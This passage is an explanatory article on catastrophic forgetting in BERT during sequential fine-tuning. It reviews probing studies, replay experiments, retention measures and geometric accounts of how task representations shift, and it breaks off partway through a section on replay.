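# Catastrophic forgetting in pretrained transformer encoders: what survives sequential fine-tuning, and whether size or architecture matters

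## Training one language model on several tasks in turn

Catastrophic forgetting is a neural network's abrupt loss of a learned ability, caused by training the same network on something else. Researchers have studied it since the end of the 1980s, in networks for arithmetic, images and text. In a typical language example, an engineer trains a general-purpose text model such as BERT to sort news stories by topic, then trains the same copy to rate product reviews, and afterwards it can no longer sort the news. The obvious remedy is to retrain on all the old and new data together, but this takes computing time and only works if somebody has kept the old data. In most experiments on BERT and its relatives, researchers test whether the second round of training destroyed the lost ability or left it inside the network with no working route to the output.

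### From text to vectors to classes

A neural network computes its output from its input through many multiplications and additions, using adjustable numbers called weights. Training shifts the weights slightly after each small batch of examples, in the direction that reduces the error. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes the text model that most of these experiments start from, which is a transformer. It cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list of 30,000, and assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers, 768 of them in the base-sized model). The vectors then pass through twelve layers. In each layer, a step called attention rebuilds every token's vector as a mixture of all the tokens' vectors, in proportions computed from those vectors, so that by the last layer the vector for "bank" depends on whether the words around it concern rivers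 or loans.

The base model has 110 million weights. A large version has 340 million, with 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers. OpenAI's GPT models use nearly the same architecture, except that their attention mixes in only the tokens to the left.

Before BERT is trained on any particular task, it is pretrained on about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. The procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random, replaces most of them with a blank marker, and trains the network to predict the originals from the context on both sides. This requires no human labeling because the original tokens are the answers. BERT is also trained to predict whether one sentence followed another in the source. The resulting network, which converts text into context-dependent vectors, is called a pretrained encoder.

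To classify a text one needs a single vector for the whole of it. BERT's designers put a special extra token at the front of every input, and the final vector at that position, the CLS vector (for "classification"), stands for the entire text. On top sits the output layer, a small classifier that holds one row of weights, a class vector, for each possible answer. If *v* is the CLS vector and *w* with subscript *c* the class vector for class *c*, the model's probability for that class is

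$$P(c \mid \text{text}) = \frac{\exp(w_c \cdot v)}{\sum_{k} \exp(w_k \cdot v)}$$

and the prediction is the class whose vector has the largest product with *v*. For four news topics the output layer has 4 × 768 = 3,072 weights, a vanishing fraction of the encoder's 110 million. Several papers call this layer a "decoder", a word that more often refers to GPT-style networks.

Fine-tuning trains every weight, in both the encoder and the new output layer, on labelled examples of a task. Freezing the encoder and training only the output layer takes less compute, but fine-tuning usually gives better accuracy on the task being trained. Its drawback is that fine-tuning the same model on a second task can reduce accuracy on the first.

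### Tasks in sequence, from 1989 to 2019

In sequential fine-tuning, all of the model's weights train on one task after another, and the data from earlier tasks are no longer available. Wu, Caccia and colleagues (2022), in *Pretrained Language Model in Continual Learning*, distinguish two ways of testing the model. In the task-incremental setting, the model receives a label at test time identifying the task, so it chooses only among news topics for a news story. In the class-incremental setting, it receives no such label and must choose among the classes from all tasks so far. The second setting is harder, and the model can also assign a text to a class from the wrong task, which the label prevents in the first setting.

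*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes McCloskey and Cohen's classic 1989 demonstration, which used a network tiny by today's standards. The network learned the 17 single-digit addition problems that include a one, and then trained on the 17 that include a two. Its accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of practice on the twos, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. People also forget old material when they learn new material that conflicts with it, but in comparable memory experiments they forget gradually.

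French explains the difference in terms of weight space, the space of all possible settings of the weights. Training on a first set of patterns moves the network to a point where its errors on those patterns are small. Training on a second set moves it to another point, where its errors on the second set are small, but nothing in the training keeps its errors on the first set from growing. The shared weights cause this forgetting, but they also allow such networks to generalise.

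Two early findings bear directly on BERT. Hetherington and Seidenberg measured "savings", meaning how quickly a network relearns what it seems to have lost. Networks often relearned very fast, so some of the old learning must have survived, although later work found cases where the loss was greater. McRae and Hetherington found that catastrophic interference disappeared from later learning when they first pretrained a network on random samples from a highly structured domain. Language is also highly structured, so one might have hoped that a pretrained text model would be largely immune.

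Arora, Rahimi and Baldwin (2019), in *Does an LSTM forget more than a CNN?*, compared two older types of neural network for text. They found that the convolutional network, which scans a text with small filters, forgot less than the recurrent network, which processes it word by word. They also tested contextual word vectors from a pretrained model and found that, for tasks in sequence, keeping the vectors fixed worked better than fine-tuning them.

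In the same year, de Masson d'Autume, Ruder and colleagues (2019) ran the experiment that later studies of BERT build on, in *Episodic Memory in Lifelong Language Learning*. They trained BERT-base on five public collections of labelled text: AGNews (news stories, 4 topics), Yelp and Amazon (reviews, 1 to 5 stars), DBPedia (Wikipedia articles, 14 categories) and Yahoo (questions and answers, 10 topics). Yelp and Amazon share the same five star ratings, so one output layer covered 33 classes. Each collection supplied 115,000 training texts and 7,600 test texts. The model saw each training text once, one collection at a time. It received no signal when the collection changed and no task label at test time, which makes this a class-incremental test.

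They then repeated the run with replay, which mixes stored examples of earlier material into later training. They stored every training example seen so far and, after every 10,000 new examples, made one update on 100 drawn at random from the store. The table below gives the accuracy, in per cent, at the end of the first of the four orders they tried. The last column is for a model trained on all five collections shuffled together.

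| Task, in order of training | Sequential fine-tuning | With replay | All tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1.1 | 38.2 | 50.3 |
| AGNews | 0.0 | 83.9 | 94.0 |
| DBPedia | 0.0 | 95.4 | 95.9 |
| Amazon | 4.3 | 50.3 | 58.8 |
| Yahoo | 68.7 | 67.9 | 67.1 |

Averaged over all four orders, plain sequential fine-tuning scored 18.4%, fine-tuning with replay 57.8%, and training on all tasks at once 73.6%. The order ending with DBPedia lowers the first average for a reason that has little to do with forgetting. In that order, the plain model scored 8.1% on DBPedia just after training on it, and a separate BERT trained on DBPedia alone reached only 30.5%. Both training runs appear to have failed. These failures do not affect the near-zero scores on early tasks in the other three orders.

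Surprisingly little replay was enough. A full sequence contains 575,000 new examples, so there were 57 replay steps and about 5,700 replayed examples, 1% of the total. Near the end of the sequence, a draw of 100 held on average about twenty examples from each collection. It is hard to see how twenty news stories at a time could sustain 84% accuracy if the later tasks kept wiping out everything the encoder had learned about news. Tao, Feng and Zhao (2023), in *Can BERT Refrain from Forgetting on Sequential Tasks?*, drew the natural conclusion that much of the old ability must still be in the encoder. But replay ran throughout training, so it prevented losses as well as repairing them, and we cannot tell from the 2019 figures how far a single batch of 100 would revive a model that had already collapsed.

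Random guessing among the four news topics would score 25%, and guessing among all 33 classes about 3%. A score of 0.0% on 7,600 news stories means that the model assigned practically every story to a class from another task. The training procedure makes this likely because no example carries a news label while the model trains on reviews, so each update raises the score of one star rating and lowers the scores of all other classes, including the news topics. Even an encoder that still separated sport from business perfectly could therefore have an observed accuracy of zero.

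Question answering offers a partial check, because the answer is always a stretch of the passage and all data sets share the same output layer. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues trained a plain model on four question-answering sets in turn. It averaged 53.1 on a 0-to-100 measure of word overlap with the correct answer, against 67.8 for joint training, a much smaller loss than in classification.

### Measuring what is left

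The plainest measure is observed accuracy, the accuracy of the whole model, output layer included, on the test set of an earlier task. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, arrange these scores in a square table *R*, where the entry in row *i* and column *j* is the accuracy on task *j* just after training on task *i*. With *T* tasks, backward transfer is the average change on each earlier task between the moment the model finished it and the end of the sequence:

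$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\right)$$

Backward transfer is negative when the model forgets earlier tasks and positive when later tasks help earlier ones, which does happen. It depends heavily on how the network is trained. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained an ordinary network on twenty versions of a handwritten-digit task, each with the images at a different angle, and found a backward transfer of −0.08 after one pass over each task's data, −0.25 after two and −0.40 after five.

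Backward transfer can't show whether an encoder has lost the distinction between sport and business or the output layer no longer matches the encoder, but probe accuracy can. Tao and colleagues used probe accuracy to follow BERT-base through the 2019 sequences. They copied the encoder at some point in the sequence, attached a new output layer, called the probe, and trained only that layer on the earlier task's full training set. They then scored the combination on that task's test set. This method descends from the old savings measure, but limits relearning to the last layer.

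A probe accuracy of 88% means little by itself, since some tasks are easy. Two reference points give it a scale. The pretrained reference is the probe accuracy of the encoder as downloaded, before any fine-tuning. The single-task reference is the accuracy of the same model after full fine-tuning on that one task. Tao and colleagues call these the lower and upper bounds, but neither is a strict bound, and an encoder can end up outside them. The distance between the two is what fine-tuning adds, and the retained share is the fraction of that distance still present after the whole sequence:

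$$\text{retained share} = \frac{\text{probe accuracy after the sequence} - \text{pretrained reference}}{\text{single-task reference} - \text{pretrained reference}}$$

An invented example shows how the measures can disagree. Suppose a model trains on news topics, then on star ratings, then on some third task, and the scores in per cent are these:

| | News topics | Star ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Observed accuracy just after training on the task | 90 | 60 |
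| Observed accuracy at the end | 0 | 10 |
| Single-task reference | 90 | 60 |
| Pretrained reference | 84 | 40 |
| Probe accuracy at the end | 84 | 52 |
| Drop from the single-task reference | 6 | 8 |
| Retained share | 0% | 60% |

Backward transfer is the average of −90 and −50, or −70 points, which indicates severe forgetting on both tasks. The retained share is 60% on star ratings, where 12 of the 20 points added by fine-tuning survive. It is zero on news, where fine-tuning had added 6 points and accuracy is back to the 84% that the untouched pretrained encoder gives. The drop from the single-task reference is nevertheless smaller on news (6 points) than on star ratings (8 points), so that measure alone could suggest that the encoder retained news better. The drop on news is small because the pretrained features were already good for that task, which left fine-tuning little to add.

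The ratio is negative when the sequence leaves the encoder worse at a task than it was after pretraining, and above 100% when later tasks improve on what single-task training achieves. It is also unstable when the two reference scores are close. If fine-tuning adds only one point, random variation of half a point changes the ratio by 50 percentage points.

### Image networks that fell back to the start

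Experiments on images have found just this pattern of a small drop that hides a total loss. Several studies had reported that a network's internal vectors forget very little even while its observed accuracy collapses. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, reran the comparison and divided the loss by the gain. Their relative forgetting *F* for a task is

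$$F = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{later}}}{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

where the three values of *A* are accuracies on that task just before the model trained on it, just after, and at some later point in the sequence. This is close to one minus the retained share. The difference lies in the baseline: they use the accuracy just before the model trained on the task, which already includes whatever the preceding tasks contributed, where the retained share uses the encoder before any task at all.

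They trained an 18-layer image network from random weights on 19 tasks in turn, each with five categories of photograph. Probe accuracy on the sixth task fell by far fewer percentage points than observed accuracy did. But probe accuracy had also risen less during training on that task, because the first five tasks had already made the network's features useful for it. Both measures lost about the same share of their gains, nearly all of it, and probe accuracy returned to roughly its level before training on the sixth task. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on a different image collection and found the same quick return.

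The first few tasks were an exception, as much of the gain from them remained at the end. To find out why, Hess and colleagues added a control that any study of this kind could use. They trained a second network on the same sequence with one task left out, then probed both networks on that task. Right after the first network had trained on the task, it led by 12 to 23 percentage points. By the end of the sequence the lead was between 0.1 and 2.3 points, too small to distinguish reliably from zero. The apparent memory of the early tasks was general visual knowledge that the network could learn just as well from the later tasks.

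These results may not apply to BERT. Most of the networks started from random weights, although pretraining alone may not be enough protection. In a side experiment with a pretrained image network, the initial advantage faded quickly and the same pattern returned. The training settings also differed. Hess and colleagues made 50 passes over each task at a learning rate (the size of each weight change) of 0.001, while the 2019 BERT experiment made one pass at 0.00003, which may leave far more of the encoder unchanged. Answering the question for language models requires probing them before and after training, and a study of fifteen intent-classification tasks has done some of this.

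### What a linear probe can and cannot show

High probe accuracy shows that a simple weighted sum can still separate a task's classes in the encoder's vectors. It does not show that the model would be easy to recover, because the probe trains on all of the old task's data (115,000 labelled texts in the 2019 collections), which sequential fine-tuning by definition cannot access.

The probe is also tested differently from the original model. Each probe chooses only among the classes of its own task, as in the task-incremental setting, while observed accuracy in the 33-class experiments comes from the class-incremental setting. The gap between the two accuracies therefore reflects both the new output layer and the removal of classes from other tasks. Keeping the old output layer and ignoring the classes of other tasks might close some of the gap. Probe accuracy also does not show whether news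 stories and reviews have moved into the same region of the vector space, which matters a great deal for a model that has to handle both without a task label.

An older dispute is over how much of the score comes from the probe rather than the encoder. A powerful classifier can learn the task even from mediocre vectors, so its accuracy reflects the labelled data as much as the encoder. Tao and colleagues acknowledge the dispute over simple and complex probes and use a single linear layer, which has little capacity to learn anything intricate. However, a linear probe misses information that the encoder represents nonlinearly, so low probe accuracy does not prove that the information has gone. Somewhat reassuringly, Hess and colleagues found the same trends, with lower accuracies throughout, when they replaced the trained probe with a method that needs no training and assigns each image the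 majority class among its 20 nearest neighbours.

However, a linear probe's success on an old example is weak evidence that the encoder remembers it, because the probe itself learns something. Kozal and colleagues probed their image network on training pictures so atypical that an ordinarily trained network tends to classify them correctly only if it was trained on them. Probes on encoders from other points in the sequence still classified a substantial portion of them correctly.

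With BERT, the pretrained reference score may also be well below what the network could support, because the probe uses the CLS vector. Devlin and colleagues warn in a footnote that this vector is not a meaningful summary of a sentence before fine-tuning, because pretraining used it only to predict whether one sentence followed another. Fine-tuning on almost any classification task would make it a usable summary, and the retained share would then count this general improvement as memory of the particular task. In the invented example, suppose that a better summary of the same pretrained vectors would have scored 50% on star ratings instead of 40%. The retained share would fall from 60% to 20%, although the final encoder is the same. Leaving one task out of the sequence, as in the image experiments, avoids the problem, because fine-tuning has then reshaped the CLS vector in both models being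 compared. This requires an extra training run for each task tested.

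## BERT-base after five classification tasks and four question-answering tasks

Tao and colleagues (ICLR 2023) describe their study as the first to track BERT's probe accuracy through a whole sequence of tasks. They conclude that BERT-base can keep its ability on earlier tasks for a long time, even without replay. Most of what fine-tuning adds does survive their sequences, but the sequences are short and two of the five classification tasks are nearly the same, so it is less clear that this is long-term retention.

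### A probe every 5,000 examples

The five collections, the shared output layer and the four task orders are the same as in the 2019 experiment. BERT-base trains on 115,000 texts from each collection, in batches of 32.

During each run, Tao and colleagues saved a copy of the model every 5,000 training examples, or at the nearest end of a batch. A sequence of 575,000 examples yields about 115 copies. They measured each copy's probe accuracy on all five tasks, including those the model had not reached yet, for a total of about 575 probes per run. Each task therefore has a curve that starts before its own training and continues to the end of the sequence.

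### What survives the whole sequence

A pilot experiment probed only the final encoders, after sequential fine-tuning without replay. Average probe accuracy over the five tasks was 75.9%, 76.8%, 75.2% and 76.8% in the four task orders. A BERT trained on all five tasks together reached 78.9%, so sequential training seems to lower accuracy by only two to four points.

Wang, Mehta and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Meta Lifelong-Learning with Limited Memory*, reran plain sequential fine-tuning on the same benchmark in the same orders and got an average observed accuracy of 37.8%, about half of what the probes recover. This is also twice the 18.4% of the 2019 experiment, which used nearly identical settings, so observed accuracy evidently varies a lot between implementations. After Order 1, their model still scored 95.8% on DBPedia despite training on two more datasets after it, while the 2019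 model had scored 0.0%.

Comparing the probes only with joint training makes their results look better, because it leaves out the pretrained model as a reference. Tao and colleagues also measured that reference, for BERT-base and ten other models. The table gives their BERT-base accuracies in per cent, with the retained share calculated from them in brackets.

| | AGNews | Amazon | DBPedia | Yahoo | Yelp |
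|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained reference | 80.0 | 42.3 | 86.6 | 51.2 | 43.4 |
| Single-task reference | 94.5 | 62.4 | 99.3 | 75.1 | 62.8 |
| Order 1: Yelp, AGNews, DBPedia, Amazon, Yahoo | 92.0 (83%) | 56.8 (72%) | 99.1 (98%) | 75.2 (100%) | 56.4 (67%) |
| Order 2: DBPedia, Yahoo, AGNews, Amazon, Yelp | 91.5 (80%) | 61.8 (97%) | 99.0 (98%) | 64.4 (55%) | 63.0 (101%) |
| Order 3: Yelp, Yahoo, Amazon, DBPedia, AGNews | 94.3 (98%) | 59.1 (83%) | 98.7 (95%) | 67.5 (68%) | 57.0 (70%) |
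| Order 4: AGNews, Yelp, Amazon, Yahoo, DBPedia | 90.9 (75%) | 59.6 (86%) | 99.3 (100%) | 73.8 (95%) | 60.2 (87%) |

The pretrained encoder averages 60.7% with a probe, and full fine-tuning on each task separately raises the average to 78.8%, a gain of about 18 points. Roughly 15 of those points remain at the end of a sequence. The 15-point figure includes the last task in each order, which is not followed by any further training. Over the other 16 scores, the retained share of the gain averages 82%.

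So the encoder does lose about a fifth of what it had gained, and the loss is uneven across tasks. Yahoo, where fine-tuning adds the most, ends Order 2 almost 11 points below its single-task reference, with little more than half of its gain left. DBPedia never falls below 95%. The amount of later training explains little of this unevenness, since Amazon loses more than a quarter of its gain in Order 1 after just one further collection, while DBPedia loses 2% in Order 2 after four. AGNews finishes Order 4 only 3.6 points below its single-task reference, but that is a quarter of what fine-tuning had added.

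### Spacing out the replay

Tao and colleagues also tested how much replay had helped keep the encoder intact in the 2019 experiment. They stored a random 1% of the examples the model saw and replayed some of them after every 10,000, 30,000, 60,000 or 115,000 new examples, or never. Each replay used a number of stored examples equal to 1% of the interval, from 100 at the shortest interval to 1,150 at the longest. The total amount of replay is therefore similar in every run that uses it, between 5,400 and 5,750 examples per sequence, and only the spacing differs.

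Probe accuracy depended little on the spacing of replay. It was slightly lower at intervals of 60,000 and 115,000 and without replay, but the probes still recovered most of the earlier ability. Since replay raises observed accuracy much more than probe accuracy, its main effect must be on how the encoder's vectors line up with the output layer. Tao and colleagues' explanation is that without replay the vectors of old and new tasks come to overlap, while the classes within each task stay apart.

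### Question answering without replay

The second set of experiments uses question answering. Two linear layers mark the answer in the passage: one scores each token as its possible start and the other as its possible end. There are four tasks:

- SQuAD has about 90,000 training questions on Wikipedia articles.
- QuAC has 80,000 questions from dialogues in which a student asks a teacher about a Wikipedia article.
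- TriviaQA consists of questions by trivia enthusiasts, with passages collected afterwards. The benchmark counts its web part (76,000 questions) and its Wikipedia part (60,000) as two tasks.

The four orders are again those of 2019:

- QuAC, TriviaQA web, TriviaQA Wikipedia, SQuAD
- SQuAD, TriviaQA Wikipedia, QuAC, TriviaQA web
- TriviaQA web, TriviaQA Wikipedia, SQuAD, QuAC
- TriviaQA Wikipedia, QuAC, TriviaQA web, SQuAD

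Tao and colleagues made this a harsher test than the 2019 one. They used no replay and drew 240,000 examples per task by repeated sampling, so the model trained on most questions several times. With 16 examples per batch, each task took 15,000 updates, which they judged enough for the model to overfit it. They saved a copy of the model every 1,250 updates and probed it with new layers that predict where an answer starts and ends.

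Observed scores on the four question-answering tasks never fall to zero, because all four use the same two layers, but they do fall a long way and sometimes recover. In the first order tested by Wang and colleagues, the word-overlap score on QuAC was 51.8 just after training on QuAC, 28.7 after the web part of TriviaQA, 27.0 after the Wikipedia part, and 40.5 after SQuAD, although the model had seen no QuAC questions in the meantime. Some of the skill may have survived in the encoder until training on SQuAD made it usable again. Training on SQuAD may equally have retaught the skill, since its questions are also about Wikipedia text.

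The probes scored well above the original start and end layers on earlier tasks, and their scores dropped only a little once training on a task had ended. This supports the classification result over a longer run of updates, but there is no retained share for question answering because Tao and colleagues tabulate the pretrained and single-task references only for classification.

### What the probe's own training contributes

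Some of the probes' accuracy comes from the labelled texts that train them. *Learn or Recall?* (Zheng, Qiu and Ma, 2023) attributes the high probe accuracy in its experiments partly to this access to every task's data. In the Tao study, a probe with the same training data gets 60.7% from the pretrained encoder, which has seen none of the five tasks, so only about 15 of the 76 points in the pilot can be due to sequential fine-tuning.

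The retained share removes this contribution, because the same labelled data went into both the final probe and the pretrained reference. It doesn't show how many labelled texts are needed to recover the old ability. Each replay step in the 2019 experiment used 100 examples, and the probe uses more than a thousand times as many. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the amount of data matters on this benchmark. When they fine-tuned BERT on all five collections together, it averaged 50.4% with 1% of the training data, 70.5% with 10% and 78.9% with all of it. A frozen encoder that has already trained on the task might need far fewer examples. Probes trained on a few hundred texts would have tested this.

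Some of the surviving ability may come from training on other tasks. Probe scores from before a task's own training reflect pretraining alone only for the first task in an order, but Tao and colleagues treat them as a pretraining baseline for every task. Before the model reaches AGNews in Order 3, it has trained on 460,000 other texts, which may have improved its vectors for news as well. In the image network that Hess and colleagues trained from random weights, probe accuracy rose by 25 points even on a task that never appeared in the sequence.

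Tao and colleagues did not run Hess and colleagues' control, a second sequence with one task left out, but their saved copies of the model provide a fair substitute. Just before AGNews in Order 3, the model has trained on Yelp, Yahoo, Amazon and DBPedia. By the end of Order 4, it has trained on AGNews and then the same four collections, two of them in swapped positions. If AGNews probes scored about the same at these two points, little of the 90.9% at the end of Order 4 would come from memory of the news task. The same comparison is possible for DBPedia, using the model just before DBPedia training in Order 4 and at the end of Order 2. The published table gives only the final scores.

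### Star ratings twice, and sport twice

Amazon and Yelp share their star ratings, so Tao and colleagues' plots shade the training period of one as partial training on the other. The overlap has a large effect on observed accuracy. In Order 3, Wang and colleagues' model scored 62.5% on Yelp after training on it and 4.3% after training on Yahoo. Training on Amazon brought Yelp accuracy back to 60.4%, but it fell to 11.4% after DBPedia and AGNews.

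The overlap between Amazon and Yelp does not inflate the average retained share. The seven Amazon and Yelp scores that belong to earlier tasks average 80%, and the nine scores from the other three collections average 83%. The overlap does affect how long the model can be said to have remembered a task. Yelp comes first in Order 1, and its 67% at the end looks like retention across four later collections. But the fourth collection was Amazon, so the model trained on star ratings again just before the last collection. Its final probe accuracy is almost the same on both, 56.4% and 56.8%. It would be safer to count the classification sequence as four tasks, one of which appears twice, and the question-answering sequence as three, since the two parts of TriviaQA differ only in where the passages come from.

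AGNews and Yahoo also overlap. Both sort texts by subject, and both have classes for sport and business. In *Towards a robust experimental framework & benchmark for lifelong language learning*, Hussain, Holla and colleagues argue that such a benchmark should allow a text to have several labels. They say that treating all 33 classes as mutually exclusive produces misleading updates, which cause catastrophic forgetting. A football story from AGNews could reasonably belong to Yahoo's sport class, but training penalises that answer and the test counts it as an error. This may be part of why observed accuracy on AGNews fell from 30.2% to zero during training on Yahoo in Wang and colleagues' run of Order 4. If so, some of the gap between the model's poor accuracy and the good condition of its encoder comes from how the benchmark defines a correct answer.

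Hussain and colleagues also object that the benchmark has too few tasks and too little variety among them, and that its labels reveal which task a text belongs to. Anyone with that information could train a separate output layer for each task. The label problem matters less for a probing study, because a probe is already a separate output layer.

### How long is long-term?

In the classification runs, memory is tested longest when a task comes first and no later task repeats its classes. This happens with DBPedia in Order 2 and AGNews in Order 4. Each is followed by 460,000 examples, or about 14,400 updates. The retained share is 98% for DBPedia and 75% for AGNews, so the two cases give little basis for a general rule about how quickly the encoder forgets.

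A more recent experiment gives a reason not to extrapolate from either. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, pretrained small transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only some of the grammar's rules. The models soon stopped producing the dropped rules. Internally, they kept treating a dropped rule as equivalent to the rules with the same meaning for orders of magnitude more updates, until this decayed too. Luo and colleagues attribute the slow decay to random noise accumulating in the weights. The time before this decay began scaled with the inverse square of the learning rate, while the time before the outputs changed scaled with the inverse. By this rule, lowering the rate from 0.0001 to 0.00003, the rate commonly used on the BERT benchmark, would delay the loss of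 internal representations about elevenfold and the change in outputs about threefold.

A short sequence at a low learning rate could therefore end after the outputs have changed but while the vectors are still mostly intact. How long that interval lasts for BERT is unknown. Luo and colleagues mainly studied fine-tuning that narrows the data without teaching anything new. When they introduced new rules, the models went through phases of forgetting and relearning. In their test with ordinary language, a model pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone began to lose its French representations after about 100 updates. BERT kept most of its gains over far longer training, so the timescales don't carry over from one setting to another.

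Question answering is the more demanding test by number of updates, with 45,000 after the first task. But those updates all train the same skill, marking an answer in a passage, so the model is unlikely to forget it.

Tao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is the number of tasks. They did not examine how much BERT can hold as tasks accumulate, and they know of no method for telling when a model has reached its capacity. They propose to extend the probing to longer sequences of tasks and to other types of task.

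## What moves inside BERT when sentiment analysis follows news classification

Tao and colleagues explain the gap between observed accuracy and probe accuracy by where the CLS vectors of old texts end up. In within-task forgetting (their term is "intra-task"), the classes of one old task become confused with each other, as when sport and business stories drift into the same part of the vector space. In between-task forgetting ("inter-task"), inputs from an old task land where a new task's inputs lie, so that news stories sit among the product reviews. Both kinds lower observed accuracy, but a probe for the news task detects only the within-task kind. By their account, BERT undergoes little within-task forgetting and much between-task forgetting.

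Their first evidence was a t-SNE map of the final CLS vectors. t-SNE projects vectors with hundreds of dimensions onto a plane while trying to keep close neighbours close. After sequential fine-tuning, the points of different tasks overlap on the map, and replay largely removes the overlap. But t-SNE distorts distances, so this is weak evidence that the vectors overlap in the original 768 dimensions. To measure movement directly, they needed a way to describe the region each class occupies.

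### The narrowest cone around a class

Doubling the length of a CLS vector doubles the score of every class and leaves the ranking unchanged, so the predicted class depends only on the direction in which the CLS vector points. It therefore makes sense to describe a class as a bundle of directions, which is a cone with its tip at the origin:

$$\left\{ x : \frac{x \cdot c}{\|x\| \, \|c\|} \ge \delta \right\}$$

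Here *c* is the cone's central axis, and the fraction is the cosine of the angle between *x* and the axis, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The threshold δ sets the cone's width. The cone includes every direction within about 26 degrees of the axis when δ = 0.9, and within 60 degrees when δ = 0.5.

Tao and colleagues checked that BERT's vectors fit this description. They trained BERT-base on AGNews for one epoch and sampled a million pairs of vectors for each combination of classes. Pairs from the same class had cosine similarities close to 1, and pairs from different classes pointed in visibly different directions. Fine-tuning seems to create this separation, since Zheng and colleagues found that the vectors of BERT-base before fine-tuning all lie in one narrow cone, at least on a collection of short user requests.

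The fitting procedure searches for the axis that gives the largest δ, and so the narrowest cone. It starts from the average direction of the class, finds the vector furthest from the axis, tilts the axis slightly towards it, and repeats until the axis settles. (The published formula picks the nearest vector, which is probably a misprint, because the stated goal requires the furthest.) Some labels in the data are wrong, and a single stray vector could make the cone much wider, so the cone only has to hold 95% of the class. After each fit, the procedure drops half of the vectors it still has to remove, starting with the most distant, and fits again. A class of 30,000 texts would lose 750 vectors in the first round and 375 in the second, and would reach 95% after eleven rounds.

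### A quarter turn in two dimensions

An invented example with vectors in a plane shows how a model can misclassify every old text while the old classes stay perfectly separable. Suppose the output layer has two news classes and two review classes, and that all vectors have length 1, so that each score is simply the cosine of an angle. Before the model trains on reviews, sport stories point within 5 degrees of their class vector at 150°, and business stories within 5 degrees of theirs at 110°. Training on reviews then turns all the news stories clockwise by 90 degrees and leaves the class vectors in place. The scores for a story in the middle of each bundle are:

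| | Sport (150°) | Business (110°) | One star (60°) | Five stars (20°) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport story before, at 150° | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.00 | −0.64 |
| Business story before, at 110° | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Sport story after, at 60° | 0.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Business story after, at 20° | −0.64 | 0.00 | 0.77 | 1.00 |

After the rotation, the model labels every sport story a one-star review and every business story a five-star review, so its observed accuracy on news is zero. The sport and business vectors are still 40 degrees apart, and a line through the origin at 40° separates them without error. A new output layer for the news task would therefore score 100%.

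A task label would not help this model. Even if limited to the two news classes, it would label every story "business" and be right half the time, no better than guessing.

Rotating BERT's representations of the news stories back by 55 degrees leaves every prediction wrong, but rotating them back by 80 degrees makes every prediction right again without changing the output layer. Accuracy can therefore jump from zero to perfect within 25 degrees, which may be part of why a small amount of replay is so effective.

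But replacing the output layer cannot always fix the problem. If one-star reviews also point towards 60°, no output layer of this kind can tell them from sport stories, however long it trains. This overlap is a more serious problem than class vectors that point the wrong way.

### News vectors after 30,000 reviews

Tao and colleagues trained BERT-base on all the AGNews texts and then, without replay, on 30,000 Amazon reviews. The second stage took about 940 updates, a quarter of the Amazon training in the full sequences. News probes still scored well afterwards. The researchers interpreted the t-SNE map as showing that the news vectors had rotated into the region of the reviews.

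They suspected that the vectors had moved in an orderly way, so that stories with similar vectors before the Amazon training still had similar vectors afterwards. To test this, they found each news story's nearest neighbours within its class before the training. After the training, they fitted a new cone to each class and computed the cosine between each story and the new axis. They then correlated each story's cosine with the summed cosines of its old neighbours. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relation, and 0 would mean none.

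| Number of neighbours | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| 25 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.72 |

The number of neighbours has little effect, but the results differ by class. Class 2 is much weaker than the others and less stable, with a spread of about ±0.10 against ±0.03 or ±0.04 elsewhere. Tao and colleagues number the classes without naming them. If they kept the data set's numbering, which Hugging Face's *ag_news* page gives as World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech, class 2 is Sports.

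That would be odd, because Sports is the easiest of the four classes to recognise. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) found that 55% of the 475 test errors made by a BERT-base model trained on AGNews were confusions between Business and Sci/Tech, and that the model was least likely to mislabel Sports stories. Possibly the Sports vectors lie so close together that small shifts reorder them. A class can apparently lose much of its internal order and still be easy to tell from the rest, so the correlations are poor evidence about separation between classes. The probe scores are much better evidence, and they had already shown that most of this separation survives.

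The correlations also don't show that neighbouring stories stay neighbours. Two vectors on opposite sides of a cone make the same angle with its axis, and in 768 dimensions many directions share any given angle. The result may mean only that typical stories stay typical. A story about a technology company's earnings probably lies near the edge of its class both before and after the training on reviews, and so do the stories most like it. Tao and colleagues also don't report the correlation just before the Amazon training, which would show how high a figure to expect at best.

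Studies of image networks have tested orderly movement more directly, by fitting one linear map between the old vectors and the new ones. In *Lost or Hidden?*, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) used the old task's training images to fit a map from the vectors after later training back to the original ones. They then counted how many fine-grained features of the old task, such as recurring visual patterns, were still active in test images. Many that had seemed to vanish reappeared once the map was applied, though fewer did as the number of later tasks grew. *Exemplar-free Continual Representation Learning via Learnable Drift Compensation* (2024) fits the map on the new task's images alone and uses it to move the centres of the old classes to their new positions. A plain linear map worked best. If BERT's vectors move as coherently, one could work out where the news classes have gone by running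 the Amazon reviews through the old and new encoders, without keeping any news stories.

### What replay turns

Tao and colleagues repeated the AGNews and Amazon sequence with three replays, one after every 30,000 reviews. If they kept the 1% rule from their other runs, each replay used 300 stored examples, or about ten batches. They measured the angle between the axis of each class's cone and that class's vector in the output layer just before and after each replay.

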